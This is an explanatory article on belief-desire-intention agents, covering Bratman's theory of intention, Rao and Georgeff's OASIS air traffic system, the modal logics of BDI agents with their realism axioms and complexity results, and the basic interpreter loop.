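# Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents: theory, implementation and use in controlling AI agents

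## What beliefs, desires and intentions do in an agent

In this field, an agent is a program that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing every step. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent decides what to do by consulting separate records of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs describe the world and may be false. Its desires are states of affairs that it has some reason to bring about, and they may conflict. Its intentions are the courses of action or ends to which it has committed itself. Engineers have built BDI agents since the 1980s for tasks in which conditions keep changing while the program acts, such as managing air traffic, diagnosing faults on the space shuttle and simulating pilots in air combat.

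The division into beliefs, desires and intentions comes from the philosophy of action. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that people's intentions serve functions that beliefs and desires alone cannot. In *BDI Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff argued for the same division on engineering grounds, using air traffic management as their example.

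### One aircraft and a changing wind

OASIS, a system that Rao and Georgeff describe, ran a separate program for each arriving aircraft. The program for flight QF001, for example, might have to get the aircraft to the runway at 19:00. It could ask for a change of speed, a longer or shorter flight path, or a hold. It had wind readings only from some aircraft, at some places and times, and had to estimate the rest. Other programs worked out the landing order and modelled the wind. Up to seventy or eighty programs ran at once, and in 1995 the system was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data.

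The program's beliefs include the aircraft's position, the wind it expects at the next waypoint and the arrival time it calculates from the two. In this technical sense, a belief may be just a variable or a database entry. Rao and Georgeff avoid the word "knowledge" because a belief only has to represent the likely state of the world. A belief could be wrong if, for example, the designers overestimated a sensor's accuracy or underestimated how quickly the wind shifts.

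Desires can conflict. Controllers might want the system to land QF001 at 19:00, QF003 at 19:01 and as many aircraft as possible, and it may be impossible to do all of this. The system can still hold all three desires. A goal is a desire that the agent has chosen to pursue, and the program for QF001 has chosen the 19:00 landing. Its intention is what it has decided to do to achieve that goal, such as keeping to the planned path and slowing down a little after the next waypoint.

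### Why the program needs all three

By 1995, decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that a program needed beliefs, desires and intentions, while some sociologists and distributed AI researchers doubted that these were enough. Rao and Georgeff answer only the first group. They list six features that air traffic management shares with many other real-time jobs, and derive the three components from those features.

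| Feature of the domain | In the aircraft example | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| The environment can develop in many ways | The wind shifts unpredictably | Beliefs that it can update |
| Many actions are open to the program | Change speed, stretch the path, hold | A way of selecting among them |
| It has many objectives, which may clash | Two landing times and a busy runway | Desires |
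| The best action depends on outside conditions | A headwind calls for a different speed | Beliefs and desires together |
| One act of sensing reveals only part of the environment | Spot wind readings from a few aircraft | Beliefs that outlast a single reading |
| The environment changes about as fast as the program can compute and act | The wind turns during the calculation, or during the flight | Intentions |

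The case for beliefs is the simplest. If no single reading gives the wind over the whole route, the program has to store what it learns and revise it as readings arrive. The program also has to use desires when it chooses an action, since it cannot choose without some information about what the action is for. Rao and Georgeff concede, however, that a program could generate its objectives afresh at each moment without storing them. Their argument therefore shows that desires must play a part in the choice, but gives weaker support for storing them.

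The critics thought intentions were superfluous. A decision theorist can already choose using only beliefs and desires, by listing the options, estimating the probability and value of each outcome, and taking the option with the highest expected value. The last row of the table makes this difficult. The wind may change while the program is still calculating, a risk that a faster, rougher calculation reduces. It may also change later, while the aircraft is flying the chosen path. The two established approaches handle this second case in opposite ways. Under decision theory, the program should choose again in the changed conditions, whereas an ordinary computer program, once started, runs to the end without reassessing whether it is still worth running.

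Suppose the program settles on a reduced speed at 18:40, and at 18:43 an aircraft ahead reports slightly more headwind than expected. If the program works through all its options again, it loses time it could have spent acting, and another report may arrive before it finishes. On a gusty evening, reports might arrive so often that it never finishes choosing. But if it ignores every report and the headwind doubles, it will keep issuing the instructions it settled on at 18:40, and QF001 will miss its slot.

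Rao and Georgeff's solution is for the program to store its last choice, act on it, and reconsider only when something significant has changed. The stored choice is the intention. For example, once the part of OASIS that sets the landing order has chosen a schedule, it keeps that schedule until it believes that every aircraft has landed in the given order, or until it no longer believes that the next aircraft can make its assigned time. If the wind changes but every aircraft can still land on time, the schedule stays the same. Under classical decision theory, the program would have to recalculate the whole sequence.

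The argument assumes, as Rao and Georgeff state openly, that the program can tell at once whether a change is significant. If spotting a significant change took as much computation as choosing again, storing the intention would save nothing. The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani makes the same point about a related design in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*: the check that reopens a question must take less computation than the deliberation it may set off. It follows that a program with computing power to spare for its task doesn't need stored intentions. Cariani accepts this for narrow, well-defined tasks but doubts that it holds for open-ended ones, such as deciding when to change the subject of a conversation. The case for intentions applies to agents that think slowly relative to how fast their world changes, and it should be judged task by task.

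Rao and Georgeff's argument also gives intentions a much smaller role than Bratman does. They derive only a record of the agent's latest choice and a reluctance to reconsider it.

### Bratman's theory of intention

Many philosophers of action had treated intention as made up of belief and desire. Someone who raises her arm to hail a taxi wants to hail one and believes that raising her arm will do it, and on this view she needs nothing more to act with that intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the position to Donald Davidson, who held that describing the intention with which a person acts is a way of redescribing the action in terms of a favourable attitude and a belief.

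*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) starts instead with intentions about the future. People decide in advance what they will do, sometimes choosing between options that their beliefs and desires rank as equal. If two approach paths would serve QF001 equally well, the program must still pick one, and everything else it arranges will then depend on a choice that its beliefs and desires did not determine.

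In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for deciding ahead of time. First, deliberation takes time and effort, so a person who left every decision to the moment of action would often decide badly. Second, people have to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. In his example, his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening lets his wife plan to meet him and lets him plan the rest of his weekend around the flight.

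That intention then shapes his further reasoning, because he now has to find a way from the hotel to the airport. His intentions also rule out some options. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he has arranged to see an old friend then, so he need not consider it. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, a taxi or a bus after the meeting. He still chooses on the basis of his beliefs and desires, but only among the options his earlier intentions allow. An aircraft program that worked this way would treat the intention to land at 19:00 as a problem of how much speed to lose and where, and would reject any proposal to hold until 19:05 without evaluating it.

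The filtering works because intentions have to fit together, which Bratman sees as a clear difference from desires. He can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, even if he knows he cannot do both, but it would be irrational to *intend* both. An agent's plans should be consistent with one another and with what the agent believes, and they should become detailed enough in time. Bratman calls a plan means-end incoherent when the agent has not filled in the steps it believes are required by now.

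Plans can nevertheless start out sketchy, and usually should. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), which applied the theory to the design of artificial agents, points out that an agent with limited foresight gains little from fixing details far ahead. Someone may decide to buy a book without yet choosing a route or a credit card. The paper adds that an agent can also base further planning on its existing plans. For example, when she plans the rest of her day, a person who has decided to attend a meeting can normally assume that she will be there.

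The last role is resistance to reconsideration. A person who has formed an intention does not keep going back over it unless something relevant changes, and sometimes not even then. Bratman disagrees here with Davidson, who had likened an intention to an interim report, a judgement on present information that has no hold once the information turns out to be wrong. Suppose Bratman has decided on the theatre over a piano concert, and on arriving finds the tickets more expensive than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might choose the concert. But reconsidering takes time and effort, and he may have arranged other things around the theatre. If the gain from switching does not make up for this, it is reasonable for him to go in, even though he would reasonably have chosen otherwise had he been starting from nothing. This is the strongest form of the claim that intentions cannot be reduced to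 beliefs and desires, because two people with the same beliefs and desires about the two shows can reasonably do different things if one of them has already decided.

### Would a strong enough desire do the same work?

Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than the agent's strongest desire, which he called a predominant desire, because an intention settles what the agent will do. Suppose he most wants to go to Tanner Library at noon. When noon arrives, he may still not regard the matter as settled, and may go on thinking about taking the afternoon off for a concert. If he had intended to go to the library, he would have stopped thinking about whether to go.

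The reply is a good one because the strength of a desire determines which option is ahead, but not whether the agent has finished comparing options. If the aircraft program had only weighted desires and a stream of wind reports, it would follow whichever option scored highest at each moment. When two options scored nearly the same, small changes in the wind would make it switch back and forth between them, and raising all the weights would not prevent this.

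Neil Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, thinks Bratman argues against a view nobody needs to hold, that a desire is enough by itself for an intention. On Sinhababu's account, a person intends an outcome if she desires it, she believes a situation will arise in which some behaviour of hers would make it more likely, and believing that the situation had come would trigger the behaviour without further practical reasoning. Someone still wondering about the concert at noon fails the last condition, so on this account too he did not intend to go to the library.

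Sinhababu says that desires direct attention to anything relevant to satisfying them, so a desire to be at the library is enough to make a person think about buses. People rule out conflicting plans, he argues, because of what they believe they will do. If Mike believes at eight in the morning that he will go to the library at noon, he will not make other plans for noon, even if he has no desire to go yet and only expects to acquire one. Sinhababu thinks it hardly needs explaining that people don't reconsider their intentions, since they leave most of their mental states alone until something disturbs them. He thinks an explanation is needed for why they sometimes reconsider when they have learned nothing new. In his example, Susie has resolved to leave Robert and knows exactly how he will plead with her, but she changes her mind when she sees him because the sight strengthens a desire she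 already had. Sinhababu concludes that stable intentions are made of stable desires, and he doubts that Bratman's theory can explain why some intentions are much firmer than others.

This reply is serious and seems to handle Susie's case better, but elsewhere it concedes more than it appears to. The condition that action should follow "without further practical reasoning" already contains much of the settledness that Bratman said desires lacked. Michael Ridge's related proposal gets the same result by adding a desire not to deliberate further. Sinhababu rejects it, objecting that a person with such a desire would have to monitor her own mind for signs of deliberation, which is not what deciding feels like.

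The appeal to beliefs about one's own future also has a weak point. In his review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman's 2018 collection of essays, Elijah Millgram reports an answer Bratman gives to philosophers who trace the rational demands on intention back to demands on belief. People can be mistaken about what they intend, and then their beliefs may be perfectly consistent while their plans are incoherent, yet we still count them as irrational. This does not refute Sinhababu, whose claim concerns how people in fact come to avoid conflicting plans, but it does show that what a person is committed to can differ from what she expects to do.

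Whether human intentions reduce to desires and beliefs is still an open question in psychology, but it matters much less for designing programs, and the two sides nearly agree about that. Sinhababu limits his account to human intentions and grants that engineers could build machines whose intentions are made of something else. Cariani argues that reducibility is of little or no importance to a designer, because desires and intentions have different jobs in the program whatever either is made of. That seems right, since a programmer who wanted to follow Sinhababu or Ridge would have to add something to the aircraft program that works as an intention, perhaps a mark on one desire meaning that the matter is closed or a stored prediction of the program's own next moves.

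### A theory of people, a description and a design

The terms belief, desire and intention are used for both people and programs, but they play different roles in each. Bratman's theory describes how people reason and when it is rational for them to keep to their plans. A thoughtful person has to be able to accept it about herself, and this creates a difficulty that does not arise for programs. A habit of keeping to plans may benefit her over a lifetime, but when she can plainly see that dropping a particular plan would be better, carrying on looks like valuing the plan for its own sake. Bratman's answer in 1992 was that she must then reconsider, unless she has some special reason to distrust her own judgement. According to Millgram, he later came to think that limited brainpower could not fully justify keeping to one's plans, and looked for further support in the value people place on governing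 their own lives. Bratman conjectures that the designer of an aircraft program, by contrast, can simply build in whichever policy of reconsideration works best over the long run, even if it sometimes keeps the program to a plan that it would have done better to drop.

People also use this vocabulary to describe systems from outside, without claiming anything about what is inside them. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) surveys the main statements of this practice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can predict by crediting it with beliefs, desires and good sense. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the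 machine. Almost anything can be described this way. Yoav Shoham noted that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. His example shows that such a description can fit a thing's behaviour perfectly even when the thing contains no beliefs or desires. Describing a switch this way isn't useful, because everyone already has a simpler account of how it works, but for a complicated computer system, talk of beliefs and wants may be the only practical way to predict what it will do next.

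In the full sense, a BDI agent is a program with parts that correspond to beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff say that an engineer may *specify* a system in these terms and then build it without matching data structures. They recommend matching structures because identifiable beliefs, desires and intentions help the system communicate with people and other programs, and because they expected such structures to make a system easier to build, maintain and verify. Even their own working system keeps no separate list of intentions. It stores each intention as a stack of partly completed plans, much as an ordinary program keeps track of which procedure called which.

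Success in one of these uses is poor evidence for success in another. The aircraft program would land QF001 just as well if Bratman were wrong about human beings. Finding it natural to say that a program "wants" to land at 19:00 does not show whether the program stores 19:00 as a goal, though in a BDI agent an observer can check by inspecting the stored goals.

### From 1986 to 1996

The philosophy, logic and software of BDI agents developed in overlapping periods, although accounts of the field often present them in that order. Bratman began arguing in journal articles in 1981 that intentions are distinct from beliefs and desires, and published his book in 1987. Georgeff and Amy Lansky had already published their work on the Procedural Reasoning System, one of the first working programs of this type, in 1986. In 1988 Bratman and colleagues designed an agent with limited time to think, which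 they classed as a "belief/desire/intention" architecture. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque produced one of the first logical treatments of intention and commitment in 1990, and Rao and Georgeff presented their own logic, built on branching possible futures, in 1991. Rao and Georgeff's 1995 paper tried to connect the theory, software and applications, which had developed largely separately. In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language that restated the core of the Procedural Reasoning System and its successor precisely enough for proofs.

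## The logic of belief, desire and intention

The decision theorists who thought intentions unnecessary used the decision tree as their standard way of setting out a choice. The program picks an action at each decision node, the environment determines something outside the program's control at each chance node, and a number at each terminal node gives the value of the outcome. In 1995 Rao and Georgeff showed how to turn such a tree into three sets of possible worlds, for beliefs, desires and intentions, and based a logic on them. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 2013), first presented in 1991, gives the algorithm for the conversion.

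### From a decision tree to possible worlds

Suppose the program for QF001 has to choose between flying fast and flying slow before the wind conditions are known. It assigns a probability of 0.4 to a headwind and 0.6 to calm air. Flying fast is worth 8 in a headwind and 4 in calm air, while flying slow is worth 1 in a headwind and 10 in calm air. The decision tree starts with a decision node that has two branches, fast and slow. Each branch leads to a chance node, which has one arc to the outcome in a headwind and another to the outcome in calm air.

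The conversion removes the chance nodes. For the headwind, it copies the tree, deletes both chance nodes and joins each branch directly to its outcome in a headwind. This leaves one decision node and two outcomes, 8 for fast and 1 for slow. The same steps for calm air give a second copy, with outcomes 4 and 10. If the tree had more chance nodes, perhaps for the state of the runway, the procedure would repeat on each copy until none were left. Each remaining tree is a possible world, which describes one state of the environment and whose branches are all choices open to the program.

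The algorithm makes one copy for each state of the wind. Treating the two chance nodes separately would produce four copies, including a world with a headwind if the program flies fast and calm air if it flies slow. Rao and Georgeff exclude such worlds as invalid.

| World | Probability | Value of flying fast | Value of flying slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwind | 0.4 | 8 | 1 |
| Calm air | 0.6 | 4 | 10 |
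| Expected value | | 5.6 | 6.4 |

The probabilities attach to whole worlds, so they go into the belief relation. This relation links the program's present situation to the worlds it considers possible (its belief-accessible worlds). The payoffs attach to paths within a world and go into the desire relation. At this stage both relations lead to the same trees, although a designer can delete worthless paths from the desire worlds. In Rao and Georgeff's example, a congressman called Phil believes that he could retire but does not seriously consider it, so retirement is a branch in his belief worlds but not in his goal worlds.

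The program forms its intentions last, by comparing expected values. Flying fast has an expected value of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6, and flying slow has 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4. The program therefore removes the fast path from both worlds, and the resulting worlds are its intention-accessible worlds. It removes the fast path even from the headwind world, where flying fast is worth 8 and flying slow is worth 1. It can't keep the best path in each world because it has to choose before it knows which world it is in.

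A different decision rule can produce a different intention from the same tree. A cautious program might use maximin, which picks the action with the best worst case. Flying fast never yields less than 4, while flying slow can yield 1, so this program would intend to fly fast. Rao and Georgeff therefore mark each intention with the rule that produced it.

The decision rule also affects whether the intention is conditional. Phil can keep his House seat, worth 200 to him, or run for the Senate, worth 300 if he wins and 100 if he loses. He can take an opinion poll first. Under maximin, he intends to stand for the House whatever the poll shows. If he maximises expected value, he intends to take the poll, then run for the Senate if the result is favourable and stand for the House if it is not. The Senate has the higher expected value only when his chance of winning is above one half, so the poll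 is useful if it can move his estimate across that threshold. A wind report would help the aircraft program in the same way if it arrived before the program had to choose. The program could then fly fast in a headwind and slowly in calm air, for an expected value of 9.2.

This account assumes a decision tree without explaining where it comes from. Rao and Georgeff suggest that earlier intentions help determine it. Phil may be choosing between House and Senate because he already intends to be rich and famous, and if he had already settled on the Senate, his tree would have no House branch. This is Bratman's point that prior intentions give the agent problems to solve and rule out some of the solutions.

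### What goes missing with the numbers

The 1995 logic reduces probabilities and payoffs to yes-or-no values. An agent either believes a proposition or doesn't, and the same goes for desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff made this change because designers often lack good estimates of these numbers, and because the numerical model does not cover how an agent should treat decisions it has already made.

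In the example, the yes-or-no record shows only that a headwind is possible, as it would if the probability were 0.01, and it omits that slow beat fast by only 0.8. Flying fast becomes the better choice once the probability of a headwind passes 6/13, or about 0.46. A new forecast that raised it from 0.40 to 0.47 should therefore reverse the decision, but a program with only the yes-or-no record could not work that out. This complicates the argument that a program should reconsider only when something significant has changed. The program would need the discarded numbers to judge significance, so the designer has to supply that judgement separately.

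The version of the logic in Rao and Georgeff's deliberation paper has operators for probabilities and payoffs. PROB(φ) is the total probability of the belief-accessible worlds in which φ is true, so PROB(headwind) = 0.4. PAYOFF(ψ) ≥ α means that every path in the goal worlds that fits the description ψ is worth at least α. The highest such α is 4 for flying fast and 1 for flying slow. These are the worst cases that maximin compares, so an expected-value calculation has to combine the payoffs of individual paths with the probabilities.

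### Formulas about branching futures

Since each world is a tree, a formula about the future has to specify which branches it covers. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, adapt the notation of a temporal logic that computer scientists use for reasoning about programs. Along a single path, ◇p means that p is eventually true, □p that p is always true, ○p that p is true at the next moment, and p U q that p stays true until q is. Two further operators concern the paths that leave a given moment:

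- optional(ψ): ψ is true of at least one path.
- inevitable(ψ): ψ is true of every path. This is the same as ¬optional(¬ψ).

The formula optional(◇landed) means that the aircraft can still land, and inevitable(◇landed) means that it will land whatever anyone does. In one of Rao and Georgeff's examples, it is optional that John will eventually visit London, but inevitable that one plus one will always be two.

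The operators BEL, GOAL and INTEND turn these formulas into statements about the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. BEL(φ) is true at a given moment if φ is true at that moment in *every* belief-accessible world. GOAL(φ) and INTEND(φ) work in the same way with the goal-accessible and intention-accessible worlds. In the wind example, BEL(headwind) and BEL(calm) are both false, because one of the two belief worlds has a headwind and the other has calm air. BEL(optional(◇done(fast))) is true, because both worlds contain a path on which the program flies fast. After deliberation, INTEND(inevitable(◇done(slow))) is true, because the program flies slow on every path in the intention worlds.

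The notation distinguishes the program's ignorance of the wind, which it represents as several worlds, from the program's freedom to choose a speed, which it represents as several branches within a world. In Cohen and Levesque's earlier logic, each world was a single line of events with no branches, so the set of worlds had to represent both.

### What the axioms require of an agent

Rao and Georgeff adopt a standard set of axioms for belief, known as KD45. Each letter or number stands for one axiom, and all but K correspond to a condition on how worlds are linked. Singh, Rao and Georgeff set this out in *Formal Methods in DAI*, a textbook chapter on distributed AI.

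| Axiom | Formula | What it requires | Condition on the worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | BEL(φ) ∧ BEL(φ → ψ) → BEL(ψ) | The agent believes what follows from its beliefs | None |
| D | BEL(φ) → ¬BEL(¬φ) | Its beliefs do not contradict one another | At least one world is accessible |
| 4 | BEL(φ) → BEL(BEL(φ)) | If it believes something, it believes that it does | A world accessible in two steps is accessible in one |
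| 5 | ¬BEL(φ) → BEL(¬BEL(φ)) | If it lacks a belief, it believes that it lacks it | Worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other |

The set leaves out the axiom BEL(φ) → φ, which would make every belief true, so the aircraft program can be wrong about the wind. A program that keeps its beliefs in a finite list can satisfy axioms 4 and 5 by checking the list, although they sound demanding for a person.

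Desires and intentions satisfy only K and D. Under K, the agent desires, or intends, whatever follows from its desires or intentions taken together. D keeps each set consistent, so a program cannot intend both to land at 19:00 and to still be in the air at 19:05. This is Bratman's consistency requirement for intentions, but it conflicts with the same 1995 paper's informal account of desires, which allows them to clash. The 1991 logic avoids the conflict by using GOAL and defining goals as chosen desires that are consistent. The "desires" of the 1995 axioms are best read as goals in that sense.

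A logic for conflicting desires would have to weaken K as well as drop D, because anything follows from a contradiction. In TeamLog, a logic for teams of agents that Dziubiński (2021) works with in *Modal context restriction for multiagent BDI logics*, goals obey K but not D, so they can be inconsistent. If an agent in such a logic has the goal of landing at 19:00 and the goal of not landing at 19:00, then by K it also has every other goal, including crashing.

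Rao and Georgeff add axioms that connect the three attitudes to each other and to action. An agent that intends something believes that it intends it. If it intends a single basic action now, it does that action: INTEND(does(e)) → does(e). Here "does" covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, because the environment determines whether an attempt succeeds. They point out that a thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who never tries leave the world in different states. Under this axiom, an agent with several actions still open cannot act intentionally until it has chosen one.

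### Three versions of realism

An agent's goals should bear some relation to what it thinks possible, and the logics differ over what that relation is. Cohen and Levesque's condition, called realism, is that the agent picks its goal worlds from among its belief worlds. Anything true in all the belief worlds is then true in all the goal worlds:

BEL(φ) → GOAL(φ)

This keeps the agent from pursuing what it believes impossible, but it also turns every belief into a goal. An aircraft program that believed a storm would close the runway at 20:00 would have the storm as a goal. This is tolerable only if "goal" means just "true in all the futures the agent has selected", which is much weaker than something the agent is trying to bring about.

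Rao and Georgeff's own 1991 condition, strong realism, runs in the other direction. Every belief world must contain a goal world, which they call a sub-world: the same tree with some of its branches cut off. If the agent has an option as a goal, it must then believe that it has that option:

GOAL(optional(ψ)) → BEL(optional(ψ))

Strong realism requires the agent to believe that some path leads to its goal in every world it considers possible, though not that it will succeed. This rules out some goals that are reasonable to try for. In Rao and Georgeff's account of OASIS, there is a belief world for each possible wind speed, and the desired paths are those that reach the airport at the assigned time. Suppose that one of the winds the program considers possible is too strong for the aircraft to arrive by 19:00 at any speed. In that world no path reaches the airport on time, so the program does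 not believe that a 19:00 landing is an option, and strong realism forbids it to have the landing as a goal. A sensible program would still try for 19:00 until it knew the wind was that strong.

Weak realism requires only that the goal worlds and the belief worlds overlap. The agent may pursue anything that it does not believe to be ruled out:

GOAL(optional(ψ)) → ¬BEL(inevitable(¬ψ))

Now the program can aim for 19:00 despite the strong wind. It can also do so if it considers a hundred winds possible and ninety-nine of them make the landing impossible. The logic records whether each wind is possible but not how likely it is, so it treats a near-certain goal the same as a very unlikely one.

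Weak realism fits Bratman's theory better than the other two. He held that an agent should not intend what it believes it will not do, but may intend something without believing that it will succeed. Rao and Georgeff call this the asymmetry thesis in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), and concede that their strong condition captures only a weak form of it. Cohen and Levesque's condition captures more of it but leaves a different problem with the side effects of what an agent intends.

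### The patient and the dentist

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt. She does not intend the pain. She won't look for another way to suffer if the filling turns out to be painless, and she may take a strong painkiller beforehand. But under realism the pain is one of her goals, because whatever she believes is true in all her goal worlds. She believes that a filling always brings pain, and she has the filling in all those worlds, so she has the pain in all of them too. Cohen and Levesque's more elaborate notion of a persistent goal avoids this result only if she may later stop believing that the filling will hurt.

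Rao and Georgeff block the inference by adding a goal world. Suppose the patient has one belief world with two branches. On one she goes to the dentist and has both the filling and the pain, and on the other she stays at home and has neither. Her first goal world is this belief world without the branch on which she stays at home. Strong realism requires every belief world to contain a goal world, so the first goal world is enough to satisfy it. It does not require every goal world to come from a belief world, so a second goal world can contain a filling without pain, even though the patient believes that this never happens.

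The filling takes place in both g1 and g2, so it is a goal. The pain occurs only in g1, so it is not a goal. Rao and Georgeff's general result is that the following formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one model of the logic makes it true:

GOAL(φ) ∧ BEL(inevitable(□(φ → γ))) ∧ ¬GOAL(γ)

The same construction works for intentions. It works no matter how firmly or how long the patient holds her belief about the pain, and she can still use that belief when deciding whether to take a painkiller.

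The proof is sound, but the conversion from a decision tree could never produce the extra world, g2, because it builds every goal world from a belief world. In the deliberation paper, Rao and Georgeff require the match in both directions, which makes the pain one of the patient's goals again. They call this requirement very strong and refer to their other papers for ways to relax it. A designer who starts from a decision tree and wants to avoid unwanted goals therefore has to add worlds that the agent believes impossible, and the tree doesn't show which ones to add.

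The construction also permits too much. The patient believes that a filling always involves drilling, just as she believes that it always involves pain. But drilling is a necessary means, and on Bratman's account she would be means-end incoherent if she never came to intend it. Both beliefs have the form □(φ → γ), and nothing in the logic distinguishes a means from a side effect. The logic correctly allows her to intend the filling without intending the pain, but it also allows her to intend the filling without ever intending the drilling.

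It also does not block consequences that follow by logic alone. "The aircraft lands" entails "the aircraft lands or crashes". An agent that intends to land therefore also intends to land or crash, by K and the rule that the agent intends every logically valid formula. This is harmless if INTEND(φ) means only that φ is true in every future the agent has selected, but it fits poorly with the idea that intending something means aiming at it.

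### Agents that believe everything that follows

Applying the same two principles to belief leads to the best-known objection to logics of this kind, logical omniscience. An agent that satisfies them believes every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs. The objection is especially damaging for BDI agents. The argument for giving a program intentions was that it cannot calculate fast enough to keep up with its surroundings, but a logically omniscient agent would already believe anything it could calculate from its beliefs, so it would not need the intentions the logic was designed to represent. For example, if OASIS's beliefs about the wind, the separation rules, the cost of delay and the performance of seventy aircraft together fixed the best landing order, a logically omniscient OASIS would already believe that this order was best.

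Rao and Georgeff admit the problem in their 1991 paper and name a partial remedy, a semantics from the logician Brian Chellas that gives up K and the rule about valid formulas. An agent could then believe that there is a headwind, and that a headwind makes 19:00 impossible, without believing that 19:00 is impossible. But a designer could no longer assume that the agent draws even the simplest conclusions. Rao and Georgeff still use the traditional semantics.

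A better defence is available if the designer, rather than the program, reasons in the logic. Singh, Rao and Georgeff distinguish the language an agent reasons in while it runs from the language a designer uses to specify the agent and prove things about it. They doubt that one language can be both as fast as the agent needs and as expressive as the designer needs. In the designer's language, omniscience is an idealisation, like a frictionless surface in mechanics. This only partly answers the objection, because a proof about the ideal agent applies to a real program only where the program draws the inferences that the proof relies on, and the designer has to check that separately.

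### The cost of reasoning in the logic

Even a designer in no hurry needs to know how long the reasoning takes. Researchers usually measure this by the complexity of the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether any model makes a given formula true. Dziubiński explains that satisfiability matters in practice because checking whether any system could meet a specification is a satisfiability problem, and so are many of the inferences an agent would make if it reasoned in the logic itself.

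For one agent, and without the temporal operators, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The memory required grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula, but known methods can take exponential time. Adding the realism axioms, or the axioms that make an agent aware of its own goals and intentions, does not raise the complexity. Dziubiński, Verbrugge and Dunin-Kȩplicz, in *Complexity issues in multiagent logics*, found that the individual part of TeamLog is also PSPACE-complete, which makes it no harder than a logic with a single operator. Using three attitudes instead of one therefore adds little to the worst-case difficulty.

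Reasoning in a BDI logic becomes harder when the logic includes time or the shared attitudes of a group. *Decision procedures for BDI logics* (Rao and Georgeff, 1998) gives complete axiom systems for a family of branching-time BDI logics, along with procedures that decide whether a formula is satisfiable. It shows that these procedures are no more complex than those for the underlying temporal logic, although for branching-time logics that complexity is already exponential or worse. A group has a common belief if every member believes something, every member believes that every member believes it, and so on without end. Even without time, operators of this kind make satisfiability EXPTIME-hard, which means that any method takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem remains EXPTIME-hard when formulas are limited to two levels of nested operators.

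The usual response is to work with a smaller language. Bulling and Hindriks judge the better-known agent logics too complex for practical use in reasoning about other agents' mental states, so they look for less complex fragments of a linear-time BDI logic. Dziubiński restricts which operators may appear inside others. This brings the complexity of his team logic back down to PSPACE, and a stricter version combined with a limit on nesting brings it down to NP, the level of ordinary propositional logic. These are worst-case results, and a short specification may be easy to check in any of the systems. But the features that raise worst-case complexity are the ones a designer of OASIS would most want, namely branching futures and beliefs shared among many programs.

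### Which axioms, and for which program?

Every version of realism has a counterexample, but Rao and Georgeff argue that there need not be a single right logic. Designers build agents for different purposes, so the logic should offer a family of systems to choose from, as modal logic in general does. Rao and Georgeff construct this family by varying how the sets of belief, desire and intention worlds overlap and whether the trees in one set are sub-worlds of the trees in another. This gives twelve systems, including the three versions of realism.

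The reply is convincing for engineering. A program that should never start what it might be unable to finish could use strong realism, and one that should attempt goals it is unlikely to achieve could use weak realism. But if the designer chooses the axioms to suit the application, they are part of the specification and cannot also serve as evidence about what intention is. Rao and Georgeff are not entirely neutral between the systems. They report that the system in which the three sets of worlds overlap satisfies both the asymmetry thesis and the requirement about side effects, while systems built on sub-worlds satisfy only some of these properties.

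It remains unclear whether any of the twelve systems describes a program that anyone has run. Wooldridge (1992) complained in his doctoral thesis that logics of belief and desire contained little about the architecture of actual agents and assumed perfect reasoners. Rao and Georgeff agree that a theorem prover for their logic could not control an aircraft, because it might take unlimited time to reach a conclusion, and they propose using one only offline, to reason about the agent's behaviour. They describe the working program's stacks of partly completed plans as an efficient way of capturing the paths in the intention worlds, but they do not prove that the stacks obey the axioms.

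Their description of OASIS shows how much an implementation can differ from the model. In the model, an aircraft program has a branch for every combination of speed and altitude within its limits, removes those that miss the assigned time, and keeps the best of the rest for fuel and performance. The implemented program never has most of those branches, because its designers included only the most fuel-efficient trajectories when they wrote its plans.

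## How a BDI interpreter runs

The hand-written plans in OASIS are part of a simplified version of a more general program. Rao and Georgeff first describe the general program, a loop that closely follows their theory, and then explain how they changed it to make it fast enough to handle air traffic. Programmers call such a loop an interpreter because it determines what the agent does next from the agent's beliefs, goals and plans.

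### The abstract loop

The loop works with the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions and with a queue of events. An event is anything that may call for a response, such as a wind report or a new goal, and the program registers it only after it has happened. Once the program has its starting beliefs and goals, it repeats seven steps:

1. *Generate options.* The program reads the queue and lists the courses of action open to it. If the queue contains a new landing time of 19:00 for QF001, the options might be to slow down, fly a longer path or hold.
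2. *Deliberate.* It selects some of these options.
3. *Update the intentions.* It adds the selected options to the intentions it already has.
4. *Execute.* If an intention calls for a basic action at this moment, such as requesting a lower speed, the program performs it.
5. *Collect events.* Anything that happened outside the program during the pass joins the queue. Events inside the program, such as a new subgoal, join it as they occur.
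6. *Drop what has succeeded.* When QF001 lands, the program deletes the desire to land it and the intention that served this desire.
7. *Drop what has become impossible.* If QF001 can no longer reach the runway by 19:00, the program deletes that desire and intention too.

A wind report that arrives during step 2 has no effect until the next pass, so the program's reaction time depends on how long each pass takes. Nothing in the loop limits that time.

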